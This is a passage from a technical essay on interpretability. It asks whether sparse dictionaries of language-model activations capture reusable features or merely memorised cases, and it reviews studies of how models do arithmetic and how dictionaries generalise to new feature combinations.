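For the network trained on few examples, a correct dictionary would have one latent per example, not one for each of the 10,000 features that the researchers used to generate the data.

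Adam Jermyn replicated the experiment in a comment published with the paper and looked for what causes the switch. Networks began to represent general features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the data, whether the features were common or rare. Changing the penalty on large weights did not affect when the switch happened. The pattern was less clean in networks with more than two hidden dimensions.

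Jermyn also repeated single examples within a dataset of 30,000. The network stored an example that occurred five times in place of one of the five general features. When more than five examples were repeated, it stored five of them and none of the features. Repetition can therefore make a network memorise an input, but it also made Olah's transcoder memorise an input that the network had not. So if a latent fires only on a common input, we can't tell from the input's frequency whether the network memorised it or only the dictionary did.

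These are toy networks, but Olah tried a related measurement on a slightly more realistic one, which classified images of handwritten digits using 512 hidden units. For each training image, with hidden vector $z$, he looked for the direction $u$ that best singles it out, which is the one that makes this ratio largest:

$$\frac{(u\cdot z)^2}{(u\cdot z_1)^2 + (u\cdot z_2)^2 + \cdots + (u\cdot z_n)^2}$$

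Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the hidden vectors of all the training images. The ratio reaches 1 if some direction responds to that image and no other. Most images had similar ratios, but a few had ratios almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking outliers. Olah was tempted to think the network had memorised them, but called the evidence far from conclusive. The measurement is useful here because it can be made without a dictionary.

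### Memorised text

Large language models can reproduce long passages of their training data, including much of the first Harry Potter book. To study memorisation without the regularities of language, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on random binary sequences. These sequences have no structure, so no description of them can be much shorter than the sequences themselves. Larger transformers stored more sequences and needed fewer presentations of each, and the largest could store a sequence after a single presentation.

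Training on random sequences also made transformers quicker to memorise new ones. This suggests that the network learns something general about how to store sequences, even though the sequences themselves are arbitrary. A good description of such a network might need both a latent for each sequence and some reusable parts for storing and finding them.

Memorised text in ordinary language models is harder to classify. The usual test gives a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applied this test to Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and found that much memorisation happens early in training. The paper separates "recollected" passages, which occur at most five times in the data, from "recited" ones, which occur more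 often. It also questions whether exact reproduction is a robust definition of memorisation. A model may continue a standard piece of code largely from general knowledge, as Gemma may do with the MIT licence.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) uses a similar test on Pythia models and GPT-2-XL and reports that removing redundant attention heads suppresses verbatim memorisation. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of lookup table, in which one MLP neuron recognises a passage and writes its continuation with little help from the rest of the network. But the model could still store passages, because it might need those heads to recognise a passage before retrieving the rest.

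### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is a better test of the opposing case, because there is a short rule that a network could use. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models don't use it. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers located the relevant parts by activation patching: replacing one part's activation with its value on a different prompt and measuring how the answer changes. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, Llama3-8B kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for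 each type of arithmetic.

Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the result has a particular remainder. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

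To check that the model depends on these rules, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on other prompts. They also chose neurons to switch off for each prompt, based on which rules it fitted. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even early in training.

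Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This supports the opposing case only in part, because each rule covers many problems and works in combination with others. For example, "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178 as possible answers, and adding "between 140 and 160" leaves only 158. A dictionary of such rules is compositional in much the same way as the forty latents for four-digit codes, although less tidy.

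The rules also seem to work across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared how such neurons in three Llama models behaved on arithmetic written as symbols, words and code. The broad types of rule mostly matched across formats, though less so for division and for more exact categories.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for the rules: people defined the categories after looking at the neurons. A neuron that fits "the result ends in 8" might be part of a more regular mechanism that nobody thought to include among the categories.

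### A table for final digits

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and found something closer to a lookup table. For 36 + 59, one group of latents estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit. The second group includes a latent that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. The estimate only has to narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

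The row labelled "6 and 9 give 5" is reused across many sums, unlike the rows it resembles in the table for addition modulo 113. It applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, counting both orders. A complete table of final digits has 100 rows, or 55 if order doesn't matter, however long the numbers are. Such a table is a compositional part, like the single-digit sums that children memorise and use in every longer addition.

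The same latent also fired outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fired where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so it probably ended at minute 45. It also fired in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

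This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a shared representation of the last digit of a sum, but weaker evidence that it gets that digit from a table. A latent that pushes the activations towards "ends in 8" would change the prediction to 1998 no matter how the model normally calculates the digit.

The researchers also give a reason to expect latents of this kind. Suppose each number contributes separately to a latent's input, so that its activation before the ReLU is $g(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. Then

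$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

If the latent fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be too. The latent therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No single latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but latents for individual pairs can feed into another latent that detects it.

The same limit applies to the network's neurons, so the network also needs an intermediate step. But it doesn't need one neuron per pair. Several neurons could each respond to many pairs and together produce the right digit. A sparse transcoder would still tend to learn one latent per pair, because that keeps the number of active latents low. The lookup table of digit-pair latents could therefore exist only in the dictionary, even though the network does compute the last digit.

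### Addition by trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more regular method for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number $a$ approximately by nine quantities: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each $T$ gives a circle on which numbers repeat after $T$ steps, and the circles and the straight line for $a$ together form a kind of helix. The circle with $T = 10$ represents the last digit. 36 is at 216 degrees on this circle, and 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5.

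To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed. They then replaced the activation for the changed number with a helix fitted to the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activation for the original number and 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations. The helix did worse than that summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it is probably not the whole representation of numbers.

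They then traced the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with fitted sums of waves kept roughly 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

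The missing part is how the MLPs turn two helices into a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that they use identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

but they could not isolate this calculation. They also allow that it may be one of several methods that the models use together, and the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

### Where the accounts conflict

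*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents these two studies as opposing views, one favouring algorithms and the other heuristics, and tries to connect them with a layer-by-layer account of Llama-3-8B. Much of the two studies' evidence is compatible, and both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

A neuron that reads from a circle can behave like a narrow rule. Suppose its input is $\cos(36^\circ(s-5))$, where $s$ is the sum. This is 1 when $s$ ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and lower for other digits. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron fires only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it by when it fires, and Kantamneni and Tegmark by the wave in its input. Both classifications would be correct. A neuron that reads a slower wave can respond to a range such as 150 to 180.

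The Anthropic researchers see their latents as precise and approximate versions of the trigonometric method. But some important latents, such as those for sums starting with 9, don't correspond to any of the waves. The researchers also caution that their latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

The disagreement is about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Adding angles would use one operation for every pair of digits, while a table would have a separate entry for each pair. The table's entry for 6 and 9 could still output the point at 180 degrees, so finding a helix for the sum doesn't show that the network added angles.

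Feucht and colleagues found 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which is too few to give each of the 55 pairs of final digits its own neuron. The model could still use a lookup table whose entries share neurons. They warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism, so the result doesn't show whether Claude adds with a lookup table.

### Checks that separate the two kinds of table

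Suppose a transcoder for a language model has a latent that fires only on 36 + 59. Researchers can check whether the network itself has a lookup-table entry for this sum by training more dictionaries on the same network, intervening on it, and examining its mistakes. The table lists the results to expect for each of three ways the network might add.

| How the network adds | Latents that recur across dictionaries | Effect of removing the units most responsible for 36 + 59 | Typical errors |
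|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per sum | "36 + 59" | Only 36 + 59 fails | Isolated sums |
| Table of final digits | "6 and 9 give 5" | Up to 200 sums get the wrong last digit | Sums with the same pair of final digits |
| Adding angles | Positions on the circles | Many sums with different digits get worse | Near misses |

To compare dictionaries, researchers should train a new one with a weaker sparsity penalty, on data where 36 + 59 is no more common than other sums. The network stays the same, so if the latent for 36 + 59 disappears and the reconstruction remains accurate, the latent was probably a product of the dictionary's training. Deleting 36 + 59 from the data would prove less, because no dictionary could then learn a latent for it, even if the network treated it as a special case. But the reconstruction error on the deleted sum would be informative, because it should be unusually high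 if the network treats that sum as a special case.

A latent that survives all these changes might still be wrong. Some incentives to learn compound latents exist at every dictionary size and penalty, and the digit-pair latents might recur only because every sparse transcoder needs an intermediate step.

Interventions have to act on the network itself, because switching off a latent in a replacement model only shows how the replacement works. If the network calculates the last digit separately, erasing that digit should leave the size of the answer roughly right. Anthropic researchers saw this when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6 in 36 + 59 and the model answered 98. A network with a separate entry for each full sum would have no intermediate digit to erase. The last digit of 98 would fit 9 + 9, but the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6, when the 9 is suppressed,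 and the model answered 91.

This experiment is good evidence against a table with one entry per sum, but it doesn't distinguish a table of final digits from a method that adds angles. To tell those two apart, someone would have to switch off the neurons that matter most for 6 and 9 and test all the other pairs. Nikankin and colleagues came close to this test. Switching off one rule reduced accuracy more on prompts that fit the rule than on others but left most answers correct, as expected if the rules overlap. Neurons that respond to different parts of a circle could produce the same result.

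Mistakes are the easiest evidence to collect, because finding them doesn't require a feature dictionary. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, GPT-J gets 80.5% of 10,000 sums right, which leaves 1,950 errors to examine. If it gets 36 + 59 wrong but 36 + 49 and 46 + 59 right, a faulty entry for that one sum is a plausible cause. If all three answers have the wrong last digit, the fault is more likely in something the sums share.

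All three models in that test did worse on larger numbers. An imprecise helix could explain this, but so could a table with more gaps for sums that are rare in text. To tell which, researchers would need to compare sums that are about equally common. Nikankin and colleagues looked at 50 correct and 50 incorrect prompts in Llama3-8B. The incorrect ones had more applicable rules on average, but those rules gave slightly less total support to the right answer. These errors look more like the result of many imprecise contributions than of missing entries.

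The checks may give different results for different sums. A model could store the answer to 50 + 50, which is common in text, and still compute 36 + 59 from parts it also uses for other sums.

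## Predicting behaviour on new combinations of inputs

If a network computes 36 + 59 from parts it also uses in other sums, someone who knows those parts should be able to predict its answer to a sum they have never examined. They could not do this from a list with a separate entry for each sum. Researchers can therefore test a dictionary by leaving some combinations of familiar features out of the data used to build it, then checking whether it still describes the network when those combinations appear.

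### How the test works

Suppose a network processes coloured shapes, with six colours and six shapes, so there are 36 combinations. The test has four steps.

1. Hold out six combinations, such as blue squares, so that each colour and each shape loses exactly one. Every colour still appears with five shapes, and every shape in five colours.
2. Train the dictionary on activations for the other 30 combinations. Use the same data to write the labels and any account of how the latents lead to the output.
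3. For each held-out combination, write down which latents should fire, how large the reconstruction error should be, and what the network should output.
4. Run the network on the held-out combinations and on new examples of the 30 familiar ones.

The familiar examples are a control. If the dictionary does just as badly on them, the new combinations aren't the problem.

Writing the predictions down first matters because people can often find a reading of the labels that fits a result they have already seen. It also shows which inputs are worth testing. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model's choice of gender might depend on gender directly or on profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations can be reproducible, so telling them apart requires inputs for which their predictions differ.

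A dictionary of reusable latents has twelve latents for the coloured shapes, and its blue and square latents reconstruct a held-out blue square exactly. A compound dictionary has 30 latents, none of them for blue squares. The encoder described earlier adds a latent's two components and subtracts 1, so all 30 latents stay at zero and the squared error is 2, the entire squared length of the activation. A better encoder could reduce the error to about 0.33 by weakly activating ten latents, such as "blue circle" and "red square", but none of their labels would fit the input.

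The way a dictionary fails suggests where the fault is.

| Result on the held-out combinations | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| High reconstruction error on nearly all of them | The dictionary lacks reusable latents |
| High reconstruction error on only one or two | The network may treat those combinations as special cases |
| Low reconstruction error, but latents fire where their labels don't fit | The labels are wrong, or the latents are compounds |
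| Latents fire as predicted, but the output is not the predicted one | The account of how the network uses the latents is wrong |

An explanation should be tested against the network's actual output, even when that output is wrong. It passes a hard test if it predicts the network's mistake, and fails if it predicts the right answer instead.

The network's own training data also matter. A language model's training data probably include text about blue squares, even if the dictionary's exclude them. Excluding combinations from only the dictionary's training data tests whether its latents are reusable, while also excluding them from the network's tests whether an explanation can predict how the network generalises.

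### A feature with new partners

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a test of this kind on synthetic activations, for which they knew the correct dictionary. Their smallest example has three features stored in two dimensions. Two features are active at a time, with strengths $z_i$ between 0 and 1. The training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the test data contain the pair (1, 3). The task is to tell whether $z_1$ is above 0.5.

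Even a linear probe that is always right on the training pairs can fail on the new one. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, and that $d_1$ has length 2 while the others have length 1. Then

$$d_3 = -\tfrac{1}{2}d_1 - d_2$$

The probe has learned to ignore feature 2, so one unit of feature 3 looks to it like half a unit less of feature 1. It therefore reports that feature 1 is above 0.5 only if

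$$z_1 > \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}z_3$$

If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right on 75% of the new inputs. The activations still contain enough information to get every case right, because each point in the plane fits only one pair of active features. Finding that pair requires a nonlinear method.

An SAE also failed on this kind of example, even though it is nonlinear. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave its encoder an extra hidden layer, the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly for the pairs seen in training, but it assigned every point from the new pair to one of those familiar pairs. In a real network, the labels would then name the wrong features, even though they had been right on all the familiar data.

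The larger experiments have up to 10,000 features, usually with ten active at a time. Feature 1 occurs only with features from one half of the list in training, and only with features from the other half in the test. With 100 features, for example, feature 1 has 49 possible partners in training and 50 new ones in the test. When feature 1 is absent, the others can occur in any combination, so the experiment tests only new partners for feature 1, not new combinations in general.

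Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for a sparse set of activations separately for each input instead of using a trained encoder. With the correct dictionary, FISTA classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size. For this method, the paper gives the minimum average correlation between the true features and their matching latents as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another, but either value shows that the features are mostly recoverable.

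A dictionary can also be learned by alternating between solving for the activations with FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 features, this classical method classified new combinations with an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for linear probes on the raw activations. According to the paper's conclusion, this advantage holds up to 1,000 features. The SAEs' activations did not consistently improve on the raw activations.

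The classical method stopped working on larger problems. At 10,000 features, its correlation with the true features fell to about 0.3 on new combinations and was nearly as low on familiar ones, because it had failed to learn the dictionary. But the SAEs did persistently worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect.

### Replacing the encoder

An SAE can fail on a new combination because its encoder activates the wrong latents or because its decoder directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these causes by keeping a trained SAE's decoder and replacing its encoder with FISTA. If the directions were right, the new encoder should have corrected most of the failures.

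The SAEs' correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the classical method. Starting the FISTA search from the SAE's own activations made no difference. Changing FISTA's sparsity penalty helped some SAEs a little, for example raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features. More training data didn't help much either. Between 100 and 100,000 examples, ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.45, while the classical method reached 0.98 with 1,000 examples.

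TopK SAEs were an exception in small problems. With 100 features, their decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents the encoder activated were correct, so the encoder probably caused much of the error at this size. With 5,000 features, the directions were poor too, and only 3% of the active latents were correct.

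These results may not apply to the SAEs that researchers use on language models. With 100 features, ten of them active, the ReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, so we can't learn much from their failures about the effects of strong pressure towards sparsity.

The paper also doesn't establish whether the wrong directions are compounds. It measures how similar each decoder direction is to the matching true direction, whether its length is right, and whether the right latents fire, but not what a wrong direction is made of.

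Simple compounds are unlikely in the larger problems. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity was only about 0.2 to 0.35, well below the 0.71 expected for compounds of two equal parts or the 0.58 expected for three. This setup also provides little incentive to learn pairs, because with 100 features and ten active, each input contains 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and the dictionary has only 100 latents.

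Because the true directions are known, someone could check this by using FISTA to express each wrong direction as a sparse sum of true ones. A compound would need two or three true directions, while a direction that training had failed to find would need many. Until someone runs this check, the experiment is good evidence that SAEs can fail on new combinations, but not that compound latents cause the failure.

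Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b, on eight text classification datasets. For Gemma, the average accuracy was 95.8% with the classical method, 95.6% with raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. The test texts were new, but they did not hold out any combinations of concepts. They write that no public benchmark for natural language holds out such combinations.

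### Adding adjectives to a noun

The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues comes closer to testing combinations in a language model, but it is not a strict held-out test because the researchers used existing dictionaries and did not remove the test phrases from the training data.

The researchers put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives to each, so that "shovel" might become "yellow shovel" and then "old yellow shovel". They looked only at the latents active on the noun itself. If $F_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and $F_k$ is the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share of lost latents is

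$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

where the numerator counts the latents in $F_0$ that are missing from $F_k$. If latents simply added up, $R_k$ would be close to zero.

The loss was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective caused the largest loss, and the other four together added about 20 percentage points. A single adjective caused a greater loss in later layers, approaching 50%. The pattern was broadly similar in five sizes of Gemma 3, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

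Many of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. Bolik and colleagues tested this by applying each layer's SAE to the activations of all earlier layers. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had fired in an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The network may therefore have used the property earlier and then stopped representing it. This evidence is indirect, since an SAE trained on one layer may respond differently to the activations of another.

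One possible fault in the dictionary is interference between the new latents and the old ones. Adding random decoder directions to a noun's activation produced similar losses in some layers, but these losses did not increase with depth as the losses for real phrases did.

The other possible cause is feature absorption, in which a latent for the whole phrase stops a more general one from activating. The Gemma dictionaries are Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of different sizes, partly to reduce absorption. They lost latents at rates similar to those of other SAEs, so Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. But this comparison is weaker than it looks because the other SAEs were trained on different language models, and some were TopK SAEs, which can't pass this test in any case.

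They also checked whether the lost latents had been strongly suppressed. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had fired earlier had encoder values near zero on the noun, before the nonlinearity, and few had clearly negative values. Bolik and colleagues take this to mean that the network no longer contained the property there. But an absorbed latent can also have a value of exactly zero, as the "starts with S" latent did on "short" in the simplified example, so we can't use a value near zero to decide which explanation is right.

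Label scores were of little use for predicting which latents would be lost. Lost latents tended to score slightly lower than latents that stayed active, but the ranges overlapped.

### Did the dictionary fail, or did the network change?

A latent can be lost because it is working correctly. A latent that means "noun directly after an article" should be active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", where an adjective comes between the article and the noun. Latents like this could explain why the most latents are lost when the first adjective is added.

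The measure $R_k$ counts every latent active on the noun, whatever its label. A stricter test would use the labels to predict which latents should stay on, and count only the ones that turned off unexpectedly. It could also replace one adjective with another, as in "yellow shovel" and "rusty shovel", which keeps the noun in the same place. The results for later adjectives hint at what this might show. Adding a fifth adjective changes the form of the phrase much less than adding the first, but some latents still disappeared.

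Even then, the network might not represent "yellow shovel" as a sum. Researchers can check this without a dictionary by comparing changes in the activation $x$ for different nouns:

$$x(\text{yellow shovel}) - x(\text{shovel}) \approx x(\text{yellow car}) - x(\text{car})$$

If the two differences are nearly the same for many nouns, the network adds "yellow" in a regular way, and a dictionary in which the noun's latents turn off fails to capture that regularity. If the differences vary a lot, the network also changes the noun's representation, and some latents would turn on and off even in a perfect dictionary.

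A linear probe can also help. If a probe for "shovel", trained on other phrases, still detects the shovel in "yellow shovel" when the shovel latent does not activate, the failure is probably in the dictionary. If the probe fails, the result is harder to interpret, because probes can fail on new combinations when features are in superposition, as the probe for feature 1 did in the example with three features.

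### Simplified models that stop matching the original

The same test applies to other simplified descriptions of a network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested a method older than SAEs. It keeps only the few directions along which a network's activations vary most.

One experiment used two-layer transformers trained on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Some test sequences had new bracket types in a familiar pattern of opening and closing. Others had unfamiliar patterns or deeper nesting. After training, the models were nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

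Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that an attention head compares to select which earlier token to read. They used 1,000 training sequences to choose which directions to keep. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still predicted correctly, but the simplified model's predictions often differed.

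The four dimensions probably captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, which is often sufficient for easy sequences but not for harder ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same problem in a simpler network. With two dimensions kept, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. An SAE's reconstruction loss also depends most on whatever contributes most to the activations, so the SAE may well leave out weak but necessary features in the same way.

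A simplified model can also do better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the attention head read only the best-matching token, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original on deeply nested sequences. Anyone using it to predict the original's accuracy on those sequences would have guessed too high.

Similar differences appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was larger for predictions that need a precise rule, such as copying a name from earlier in the code. For one attention head, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But an unfamiliar input exposes a bad simplification only if the network needs the missing part to handle it. More deeply nested Java code revealed no difference,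 perhaps because other clues in the code indicate which bracket to close.

The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gap. This could help with dictionaries too, but any combination added to the training data is no longer new and can't be used in the test.

### Predicting which rule a network has learned

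Each description so far has failed on inputs unlike the ones used to build it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the predictions mostly succeeded but the obvious explanation for them was wrong.

One study trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A string is properly nested if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. For example, "(())" is properly nested. "())(" has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested, because the third bracket closes one that was never opened.

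Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify all of them correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The held-out strings had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, which was a new combination of two familiar properties. A network that counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks the nesting rejects them.

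All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the held-out strings, most of them consistently followed one rule or the other, but a small group instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used that shortcut on the familiar strings, or they would have made many mistakes, so no amount of testing on those strings would have revealed it.

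Li and colleagues then looked for signs of each rule in the networks' attention, using only familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the others by attending consistently more to one group. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the held-out strings. A similar relationship held in 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions.

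To test whether the network uses this head to check the nesting, Li and colleagues made every head read equally from all earlier positions. Some networks had heads that always distinguished the faulty positions in the same way, and these networks became worse at the nesting rule, as expected. But most of the heads had an attention pattern that depended on whether the string's last position was faulty. Removing that pattern made networks better at the nesting rule on the held-out strings, even though having such a head was a sign that a network followed the rule. In the question models, removing the corresponding pattern made almost no difference.

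The experiment also shows that interventions can mislead when they are tested only on familiar inputs. Making the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on the held-out ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). If switching off a latent has no effect on familiar inputs, that is therefore weak evidence that the latent is unnecessary. Researchers should repeat such interventions on the held-out combinations.

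Li and colleagues consider prediction a worthwhile goal even without the right mechanism. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know when a network will fail. But their method depended on comparing the behaviour of many small networks, so nobody could use it to check whether an attention pattern reliably indicates a rule when there is only one large language model.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

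If a dictionary passes the test, its latents still apply outside the combinations used to build it. This is good evidence that the dictionary does more than list those combinations, but it doesn't prove that the network follows the steps in the explanation. For example, the shortcut for the XOR network skipped a step and still gave the right output for every input in the original range.

Knowing the mechanism can still improve predictions. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others, which found that features with a causal role in a model predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one. They also mention the study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers used what they had learned from attention patterns to construct a kind of visual illusion for the model. This was a demanding test because the researchers had to predict a specific mistake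 from their explanation.

A small set of held-out combinations can miss rare exceptions, so passing the test doesn't rule them out. Suppose a network handles 1% of combinations by a separate rule. A test of 100 randomly chosen combinations has about a 37% chance of including none of these exceptions, and a test needs about 300 combinations to reduce that chance to 5%. Six combinations of colour and shape would be enough to show that a dictionary consists entirely of compounds, but too few to reliably find rare exceptions.

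Predictions about interventions can distinguish between explanations that agree on every output. For example, later layers might read colour and shape separately, or they might respond to each object as a unit. Both explanations can predict the right answer for a blue square. If researchers replace the blue part of the activation with red, the first explanation predicts that the network will treat the input as a red square. The second gives no reason to expect such a clean change, especially if the network has never processed a red square.

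## Testing dictionaries on tasks whose algorithm is known

We can predict what happens when someone replaces blue with red inside a network only if we know whether the network has a separate variable for colour. We usually have to guess this for a language model, but on some tasks researchers know which quantities a network computes and in what order. They can write down these quantities in advance and check whether a dictionary's latents match them. This is a stricter test than asking whether the latents look sensible, because "fires on 17 and 42" looks sensible whether or not the network has a variable for that pair.

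### Where the known answer comes from

The simplest test uses synthetic data. Researchers choose a set of feature directions, add up a few of them at random to make each activation, and train an SAE on the results. They know every feature exactly, but no network uses them to compute anything, so the test shows only whether a dictionary recovers the features, not how a network would use them.

Some networks are built so that their computation is also known. One example is the XOR network on which a cross-layer transcoder skipped a step. Setting weights by hand is slow, but Tracr, a compiler from DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each variable of the program has a known place in the network. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow given programs step by step. Because their weights are learned, they should be more like those of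 ordinary networks.

Researchers can also train a network on a task in the ordinary way and work out its algorithm afterwards. The weights are realistic, but the "known" algorithm is someone's interpretation and may be incomplete. The most closely studied case is modular addition.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs quickly, and after about 10,000 passes through them it became nearly perfect on the other 70% too. (This delayed generalisation is the "grokking" of the title.)

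The network that generalises places each number on five circles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network then adds in three steps.

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, supplies $\cos w_k a$, $\sin w_k a$, $\cos w_k b$ and $\sin w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into $\cos w_k(a+b)$ and $\sin w_k(a+b)$, using the rule for the cosine of a sum, which researchers also suspect in GPT-J, and its counterpart for the sine.
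3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\sum_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

At the correct answer, every term is 1. One frequency alone would barely distinguish the correct answer from some wrong ones. With frequency 14, for example, the answer eight places away scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is one step short of a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next-highest answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6.

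The evidence for this account is unusually good. The weights from the neurons to the output scores lie almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The predicted wave explains 93–98% of the variance in activity along each direction. The loss halved when Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions of the MLP's activations, and the network did worse than guessing when they removed only these ten.

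### The midpoint method

Another network can do the same task perfectly in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation method the Clock and describe an alternative, the Pizza. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and some of the networks used attention that weights both numbers equally, whatever the numbers are. These networks also put numbers on circles, but they take the midpoint of the two points instead of adding the angles.

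An ordinary clock face shows how this can work. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8 o'clock, which is directly opposite. Both sums are 4 on a twelve-hour clock. In general, all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to find out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle, and absolute values are enough for that, because

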